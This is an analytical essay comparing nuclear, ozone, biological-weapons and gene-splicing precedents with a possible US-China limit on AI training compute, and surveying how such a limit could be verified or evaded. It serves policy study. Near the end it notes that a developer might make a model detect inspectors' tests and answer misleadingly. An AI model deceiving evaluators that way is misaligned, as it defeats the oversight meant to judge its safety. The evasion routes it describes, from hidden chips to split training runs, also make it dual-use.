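New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

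Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020. The United States and Russia still have roughly 4,000 each, and Beijing says it won't join reductions while the gap is so large. Russia would like Britain and France included too, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

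By late September the Kremlin was saying that arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no date and announced no negotiations on limits (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). When Reagan and Gorbachev used those words in the 1980s, their governments were already negotiating about missiles, and a treaty followed two years later.

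### How far AI resembles nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison can teach us something even though AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. A useful comparison identifies which parts of the nuclear history depended on features that AI lacks.

**Countable objects.** The INF inspectors had fewer than 3,000 missiles to account for, whereas an agreement on AI would cover millions of chips. Daley considers frontier training runs reasonable to monitor for now, because they still need a large building, a great deal of electricity and thousands of connected chips. Deleting a finished model is harder to verify than destroying a missile, because the laboratory may have kept a copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that technical knowledge can spread indefinitely,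 while nuclear programmes depend on scarce materials.

The INF Treaty therefore offers a better model for limiting training than for controlling models that already exist. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, whereas no accepted test can show in advance that an AI system won't cause harm. An inspector could perhaps confirm the size of a training run, but not that the resulting model is safe.

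**Private developers.** Participants in a discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) stressed that governments built and paid for nuclear weapons, whereas companies develop most AI. But private ownership did not prevent inspection of the factory in Utah, which belonged to the American company Hercules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists restrictions on corporate activity as a likely similarity between the two fields. Still, an AI company has more reason to resist inspection than Hercules, which made missile motors for a government that could stop buying them. The AI company has millions of other customers, and its domestic competitors would like to see its methods.

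Secrecy is a problem for governments too. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a country that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and those doubts lead its rival to demand more access. The neutron detectors worked because they let inspectors check one thing and revealed little else. Inspectors of AI would need a similar tool, and nobody has yet shown that such a tool would work against a government determined to cheat.

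The SS-20 missile had no civilian use, whereas a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve hospitals and banks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is structurally impossible. This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI alone, but a weaker one against a limit on the largest training runs, which could apply to both civilian and military projects. Such a limit would be simpler to define than a military-only one, but much more expensive than giving up a class of missiles.

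In 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it thought corresponded to a yield of about 20 kilotons. Seismologists later found that the yield was about ten kilotons at the Nevada site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet one, because rock carries shock waves differently from place to place. A limit on training compute would also restrict something measurable as a proxy for what governments care about. The geology stayed the same, but negotiators would have to keep lowering an AI limit as training became more efficient.

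AI negotiators would also have less time. According to Daley, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the 1996 test ban's monitoring system. Few AI limits written today would still make sense after that long. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

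**Number of parties.** Three governments negotiated the test ban and two the INF Treaty. An AI agreement could similarly center on the United States and China, although countries that host American or Chinese computing power would have to admit inspectors, as Britain did. China is also in a better position than it was in 1963 or is in today's nuclear talks, because its laboratories are close behind the American ones and a limit would leave it much nearer to equality than a nuclear treaty would.

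That closeness helps only if both governments agree on how much a short lead matters. Daley thinks they could accept mutual warnings of large training runs if neither expects a brief lead to become a lasting monopoly, but a country in the lead that expects a monopoly would have little reason to take part. Rivals may also misjudge who is ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions how clearly they can see each other's progress in AI. The nuclear powers argued for years about how to tell tests from earthquakes, but they knew what a bomb does to a city. American and Chinese officials still disagree, within each country and between them, about whether advanced AI could cause a disaster on that scale.

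## Ozone, biological weapons and gene splicing: three other precedents

Nuclear inspectors counted missiles and watched factory gates, but other agreements on dangerous technology have relied on different checks. Scientists can detect a breach of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, by sampling the air in a neighbouring country. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. In 1975, at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed on rules for gene splicing that at first depended on little more than peer pressure.

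### Why the makers of CFCs changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up and release chlorine that destroys the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by about 2000, and in London in 1990 they agreed to end it by then.

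*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. The largest, DuPont of the United States, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity in the mid-1970s. It opposed regulation for a decade, then backed an international limit in September 1986.

DuPont's main CFCs made little money by then. American consumers and regulators had turned against CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, which left the industry with too many factories, and real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence and concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. A company official also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. DuPont expected to be good at making substitutes, but these would sell for five to ten times as much as ordinary CFCs, so customers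 would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs.

In March 1988 DuPont went further and promised to stop making the most damaging CFCs. Three weeks earlier its chairman had said the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Between the two statements, an international panel had found ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made its commercial choice in 1986.

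European producers moved later. Britain's ICI was still selling CFCs for aerosols, and European companies suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They accepted a limit only if it allowed some growth. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). After the treaty, the companies had more to gain by competing in the new market for substitutes. Thirteen producers pooled their safety tests of substitutes while racing to sell them, and ICI pressed the British government for an early switch to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine.

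Accounts differ on how strongly DuPont supported the Protocol. Smith (1998) says it lobbied for deeper cuts than governments had planned. Maxwell and Briscoe say it wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change and backed the Protocol because American law might have been stricter. In both accounts, DuPont stopped being an obstacle.

Producers without a profitable substitute resisted, as we would expect if profit explains the change. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and contrasts it with the delayed removal of methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone. Its makers and American farmers opposed a ban on economic grounds, and the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, pushed for exemptions.

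### How China came in

China refused to sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It used few CFCs at the time but was building factories quickly. The rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without China, India, Indonesia and Brazil. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) cites a projection that growth in these countries would double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the treaty's original terms.

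Members could put pressure on outsiders through trade. The Protocol's trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from January 1990 and provided for a later ban on products that contained CFCs. In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano report interviews with Chinese officials about the government's response. The ministry in charge of refrigerator factories wanted to join because it would otherwise lose export markets. The chemical ministry feared that new plants would have to close, and the planning commission thought China could not afford the substitutes. They agreed to stay out until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

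Chinese delegates proposed an international fund in 1989. Governments created the Multilateral Fund in London the next year, and China ratified the London terms in June 1991. The fund compensates producers in developing countries for lost revenue and for closing plants early, according to C2ES (2015), an American environmental think tank. China put part of its funding into a new plant to make a CFC substitute. Zhao and Ortolano consider the fund the main incentive, partly because countries that failed to report their data could not draw on it. China missed its own voluntary targets in 1996 but met the treaty's binding freeze on CFCs in 1999.

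### The emissions that nobody reported

By 2010 no country was supposed to be making CFCs, apart from small exempted uses. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, one of the most common, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly as that stock ran down. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that emissions had instead risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year. Their measurements from remote sites showed that after 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. The researchers worked at American institutions, mainly the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and in Britain at Bristol University and the Met Office.

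A change in air circulation could also have slowed the fall in CFC-11, so the researchers looked for other evidence. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes time to spread south, so fresh emissions widen the gap in concentration between the hemispheres. The gap had grown by half, and atmospheric models could not reproduce this without extra emissions. Circulation might still have accounted for up to half of the calculated rise in emissions. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely source because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, which left unreported new production as the best remaining explanation.

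*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed down the source of the emissions. The team, which included Rigby at Bristol, used stations downwind of China, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When a plume of CFC-11 arrived, they ran weather models backwards to see where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global rise, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Campaigners who visited China found that foam makers were using the gas illegally on a wide scale, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

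HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties. Chinese officials later told treaty meetings that inspectors had found only small amounts of banned chemicals, far less than the air data implied. They also reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, according to idw, a German science news service. Emissions then dropped. The table gives the figures from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), which revised the earlier estimates slightly.

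| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

The exposure probably helped, but it may not explain the whole decline. NOAA dates the decline in Chinese production to 2017 and 2018, and Montzka and colleagues did not publish until May 2018, so some producers may have stopped for other reasons. Eastern China accounts for only about 60% of the global fall. Nobody has identified the source of the rest, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station downwind.

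The damage was small. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* that the extra gas will delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the Antarctic by five to 16 months. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a lasting fall in emissions of a related chemical in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*.

### What carries over from ozone to AI

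The frontier AI industry is similarly concentrated, so a few companies can decide whether a limit works. Trade also offers leverage, since nearly everyone who trains large models wants American-designed chips. But the Montreal Protocol's trade ban stopped applying to China as soon as it joined. American chip controls apply however carefully Chinese laboratories behave, so they give Beijing no reason to accept a safety rule. An agreement modelled on Montreal would offer chips or market access to any country that joined and kept the rules.

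The fund is harder to copy. In 1990 China needed technology that richer countries already had, and the cost was modest. Today China is a close competitor and would most like computing power in return, which Washington wants to withhold.

AI companies also have no substitute to sell. A limit on CFCs created demand for a more expensive product from the same companies, whereas a limit on training would take away the product that investors are paying for. Governments might partly recreate the CFC incentive by requiring proof that a model is safe before anyone could sell it. Companies that had invested heavily in safety would then have an advantage, and they might lobby for the rule, as DuPont did for limits on CFCs.

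The ozone precedent differs from AI most in how easily violations can be detected. CFC-11 can be traced to its source because it stays in the air for decades and crosses borders, and foreign scientists could measure it on Jeju without China's permission. A training run releases nothing comparable. Even for CFC-11, five years passed between the first extra emissions and the first public report. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, but Chinese models trail American ones by only four to eight months, so an AI developer that cheated for five years would have built several generations of models.

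The Protocol does offer a good way to keep rules up to date. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone without a new round of ratification. They have also added new chemicals. Members are now reducing HFCs, for example, which turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes. A limit on AI training would need to change even more often. But voting would not help much if the agreement depended on two powers, because neither would let the other's allies outvote it.

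### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention. Diplomats had been trying to ban chemical and biological weapons together, and in 1968 Britain suggested banning biological weapons first because armies relied on them less. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, the Soviet Union accepted the British approach in 1971, and governments began signing the treaty in April 1972. China joined in 1984.

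Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same strain of anthrax can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The British draft would have let the UN investigate alleged attacks. The final text instead lets a member that suspects another of a breach complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Governments accepted this arrangement partly because Moscow would not admit inspectors, and partly because few of them thought they were giving up a useful weapon.

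The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

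Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement that let each country visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow once the three had agreed on rules.

American and British teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain. The visits led to new disputes. Western experts saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied that the sites had ever had a military purpose. The Russians raised suspicions about an Indiana plant, by then owned by the drug company Pfizer, that the American army had built for germ weapons in the Second World War. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites,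 which raised the most serious doubts. Russia kept its main military laboratories closed, and the talks lapsed in the mid-1990s.

Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories, accepted some random visits and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. Britain and the rest of the European Union supported it. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The first argument had some force, since a plant can sterilise its tanks before visitors arrive. Supporters answered that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The American government also had secret work to protect. Its agencies had built a small germ plant and a copy of a Soviet bomb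 to study the threat, and inspectors might have asked whether this was really defensive. Members have not agreed on an inspection system since.

In AI, as in biology, the same equipment can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. A data centre can train a medical model one month and a hacking agent the next on the same chips, much as a fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. AI companies also worry about their secrets as much as drug companies do. The Soviet case shows that even a big project can be hard to detect. Satellite photographs of Biopreparat's buildings did not settle what the staff were making, but Pasechnik could say. Employees of American AI companies already resign and criticise them in public, so insiders may be one of the better sources of evidence in the United States, though insiders in China would face far greater risks.

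Training a frontier AI model leaves more detectable signs than a biological weapons programme, but the incentives to restrict it are weaker. Nixon gave up weapons that his generals hardly wanted, whereas governments and companies expect AI to bring them money, scientific discoveries and military power.

### The pause before Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria related to those in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

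In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. Other gene splicing could continue. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause, although no law required it.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar the following February to decide how to resume. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms with filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, also pressed for using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do yet.

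Governments turned this into rules within 18 months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines in June 1976, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Britain set up an advisory group to review experiments and later required laboratories to notify the authorities of them. NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, as experience suggested most of the work was much less dangerous than feared.

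Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists in them knew each other, read each other's papers and depended on the same funders. Scientists who wanted to publish had little to gain from a secret result. The pause lasted only about eight months and covered a short list of experiments that any specialist could recognise.

There was also almost no commercial money at stake, but that changed quickly. Genentech, the first company to build its business on gene splicing, started in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind private firms. In early 1977, researchers at a university laboratory in San Francisco, who were competing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but outsiders learned of the breach only months later. It was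 minor, but it happened within a year of the guidelines, during the first competition with a large prize.

As with gene splicing, the people who build AI were among the first to warn about it, and some of them now call for a slower pace, but the differences between the two cases are larger. Berg could postpone his own experiment, whereas an engineer at OpenAI or Google cannot stop a training run that the company has decided on. The companies publish less than they used to, and they have raised huge sums by promising better models. No single funder has the leverage that NIH had. The nearest equivalents may be the cloud companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic. They could refuse to serve a developer that ignored agreed precautions, but several of them build competing models or own shares in their customers.

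Asilomar also could not restrain governments. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

### Whether the cases suit the conclusion too well

Supporters of an AI treaty cite ozone, while people who think treaties are naive cite Biopreparat, so each side can find a precedent that suits it. The researchers who studied the Montreal Protocol are wary of using it as a model. Pfluger thinks its combination of affordable payments and credible trade threats is unlikely to recur, and Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that climate policy will find such favourable conditions.

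One partial remedy is to look at differences within a case. For example, CFCs and methyl bromide came under the same treaty, and the three governments that exchanged visits to civilian laboratories in the 1990s could not arrange visits to military ones. Because so much else stayed the same, these contrasts are better evidence of the effect of profit or secrecy than a comparison between ozone and AI. They are still imperfect, since farmers as well as chemical companies defended methyl bromide.

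The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that governments can inspect some technologies with both civilian and military uses, despite the failure of biological inspections. The United States, Britain, China and Russia all belong to it, and its inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants thousands of times under rules that protect trade secrets. Some members, notably Syria, have still cheated, but inspectors confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared.

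The difference is partly physical. An army needs chemical weapons by the tonne, while a germ weapons programme can regrow its stock from a single vial. Training a frontier AI model is like making nerve gas in quantity, in that it is an industrial operation that inspectors might be able to check. But a copy of the finished model is as easy to hide as the vial.

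## How a limit on AI training could be checked

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country would train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP until outside experts had reviewed the plan. Neither government has proposed such a limit, which would be about twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. The limit makes a good test case because a training run of that size is an industrial operation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, argues that the political chances of an AI agreement can depend on whether each country can tell if the others are complying.

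*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that developers trained their declared models as described, that those models meet the rules, that the chips at known sites ran no other large jobs, and that nobody has a large site that inspectors don't know about. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so excellent inspections at known data centres achieve little if a country can hide another one.

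### How large a secret training run would be

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes 29 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs 289,000 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, all of them together use about 400 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces.

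| Size of run, FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips after three years of efficiency gains | Power then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 289,000 | 400 MW | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 107 | 0.15 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 11 | 0.015 MW |

The last two columns show what happens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 over three years, and negotiators would have to lower the limit from 10²⁷ operations to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ to keep restricting the same abilities. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed still further.

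### Counting chips

Inspectors could register each new AI chip by serial number at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre, and later check random samples to confirm that the owners still had them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that this would work today for new chips, because so few companies make the processors, the fast memory and the lithography machines. As a last resort, governments could shut down any plant whose output they couldn't track. That judgement covers only technical feasibility. A register shared by the United States and China would also require political agreement to let American inspectors into the plants that make Huawei's chips and to give China access to the records of TSMC and Nvidia.

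Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners, but the large data centres in its catalogue hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as the H100 could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 29 days.

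Smuggled chips would cause a dispute at the start. The smuggled chips that Epoch thinks had reached China by the end of 2025 could complete such a run in 44 days if their owners combined them. Chinese companies would have to declare chips that reached them in breach of American law, and would have strong reason to hide them unless the agreement included an amnesty.

### Finding undeclared data centres

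Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and above 5 to 10 MW it makes economic sense to remove that heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s give off about 10 MW but fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers, so a row of them stands out in satellite images. A 1 MW site, however, can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

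Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single open test of satellite detection, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But if the 10 MW threshold is roughly right, satellites would easily find the 400 MW site in the example and miss the 4 MW one. The 15 MW site, which three years later could do the same job as the 400 MW one, would be barely large enough to find.

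Inspectors could also use electricity records to find large data centres, because data centres draw steady power day and night, unlike most businesses. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to inspect each one. But a 0.1 MW site would be hard to pick out among millions of medium-sized commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the power companies' help, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the companies' records.

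These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take almost eight years with 10,000 chips, by which time the model would be obsolete, but less than ten months with 100,000.

A developer could also split the run across sixty sites with 4,800 chips each. Together they would do the same work as the 400 MW site, but each would draw less than 7 MW. Coordinating the sites would slow the training and involve more people, but developers are getting better at it. A chip register would be more useful than satellites here, because it would show that 289,000 chips were missing regardless of where they had gone.

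### Checking what known chips have done

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips have been doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to do this without handing the developer's secrets to inspectors. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.)

During a large training run, each chip holds a piece of the model in its memory. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy that piece and calculate a hash, a short code that would no longer match the copy if anyone altered it. The chip would store the hash, and the developer would keep the copy along with a record of the whole run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

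Inspectors would then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to it. A secure computer could repeat short stretches of the training to see whether it got the same results, and the record would show how much compute the developer had used. The chip would make its copies at random times, because a developer who knew the timing could cheat by briefly loading a harmless model.

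The larger a training run, the fewer chips inspectors need to check to detect it. Suppose 289,000 of China's two million or so H100 equivalents were used in a secret run, all of them were on the register, and each held a usable record. Inspectors who checked 15 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. For a run of 10²⁵ operations on 2,900 chips, they would need to check about 1,600 to have the same chance. Shavit estimated that policing runs of that size across a world stock of ten million chips would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

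The design depends on chips that their owners can't secretly alter, and no such chips exist yet. Shavit accepts that somebody with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, and relies on inspectors noticing the damage. Baker and colleagues are more worried, because the protections themselves may have design flaws. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses were found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

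Separate devices would avoid part of this problem, since engineers from both countries could examine them and attach them to existing chips. Network taps would copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, and power sensors would record how much power the chips use. Analysts would then compare these readings with what the declared job should produce. But Baker and colleagues find that the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. Power readings are also so imprecise that a small secret job could go unnoticed among large declared ones.

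*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, with a monitoring device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of on every chip. The device captures traffic for later checks that both sides can trust. The design is still schematic and does not address undeclared chips.

### Evidence from people

A large secret project also needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, and rewarding and protecting those who report a breach. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers, while each government continued its own spying.

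The chance that someone reports a secret training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 300 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it is 26%. A government could lower the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. Laboratories are also handing more of their research to AI agents, so a future project may need far fewer people.

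Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, on-chip records, network taps and power sensors. Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each catch 40% of cheats would together catch about 78%. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, so combining those two helps less than combining either with a technical method such as power sensors.

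### What inspectors could use today

| Method | What it can check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Who has them and where | Feasible now with the cooperation of governments and manufacturers |
| Satellites and electricity records | Undeclared sites above about 10 MW | In use, but much weaker for smaller sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any breach that enough people know about | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |
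| Inspectors living on site, or a shutdown | Whether known chips are running | Usable now, but very intrusive |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether known chips did only their declared jobs | Need new devices and better methods of analysis |
| Records made on the chips | How a developer trained a model | Need much more secure chips, and probably years of work |

Little of the advanced equipment for checking a limit is ready because few people are working on it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) optimistically estimates that there are barely 50 worldwide, and it considers none of the technologies mature. If governments wanted a reliable deal today, they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or switch data centres off, so a government that wanted only to slow the most dangerous work might end up stopping everything.

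IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium to develop the missing tools. The consortium would lend engineers the hardware, since one modern rack of AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The contest seems a particularly good idea, because a device that works for cooperative users may fail against a determined government.

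### What a training limit does not control

Chips have serial numbers, and two inspectors who count them should get the same answer. Tests of a model's abilities are much less certain. A poor result may mean that the model can't do something dangerous, or that the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' questions and make a public model give misleading answers. They also regard choosing technical rules that prevent harm as an unsolved problem, separate from checking compliance.

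How people use a finished model is even harder to check, because the same model can repair software or attack it. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of a treaty, that it is difficult to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, perhaps on consumer hardware that no inspector monitors.

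Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what counts towards the training limit. A model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a program, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that worked. Much of the compute can go into producing the attempts, which involves the same operations as running a finished model. If the limit counted only the compute used for the adjustments, a developer could do a great deal of this training and stay below it. A developer could also start with somebody else's open-weight model and claim that the earlier training didn't count.

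Negotiators could close both gaps by making the limit cover every operation in a model's history, including the attempts and any earlier training. Complete training records would then matter more and power sensors would be less useful, since a sensor could not easily distinguish a model making attempts during training from one serving customers. Shavit suggests that rules could also combine measures. For example, a developer that used more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on programming would have to show that the model stayed below an agreed score on hacking tests.

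A more basic weakness is that a limit on training doesn't cover the compute used to run a model. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models do better when they spend more compute on each problem, and a company can run thousands of copies together. A developer could therefore train a model with just under 10²⁷ FLOP and then make it much more capable at run time without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues see reasoning models as an early sign that large training runs may matter less. They warn that once a model is dangerous simply to run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive checks.

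A limit on training would still cover new frontier models for as long as creating them takes a great deal of compute. It would do less to restrict what companies can achieve with the models they already have.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, likely to cause human extinction if built with today's methods. The draft has 15 articles, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons.

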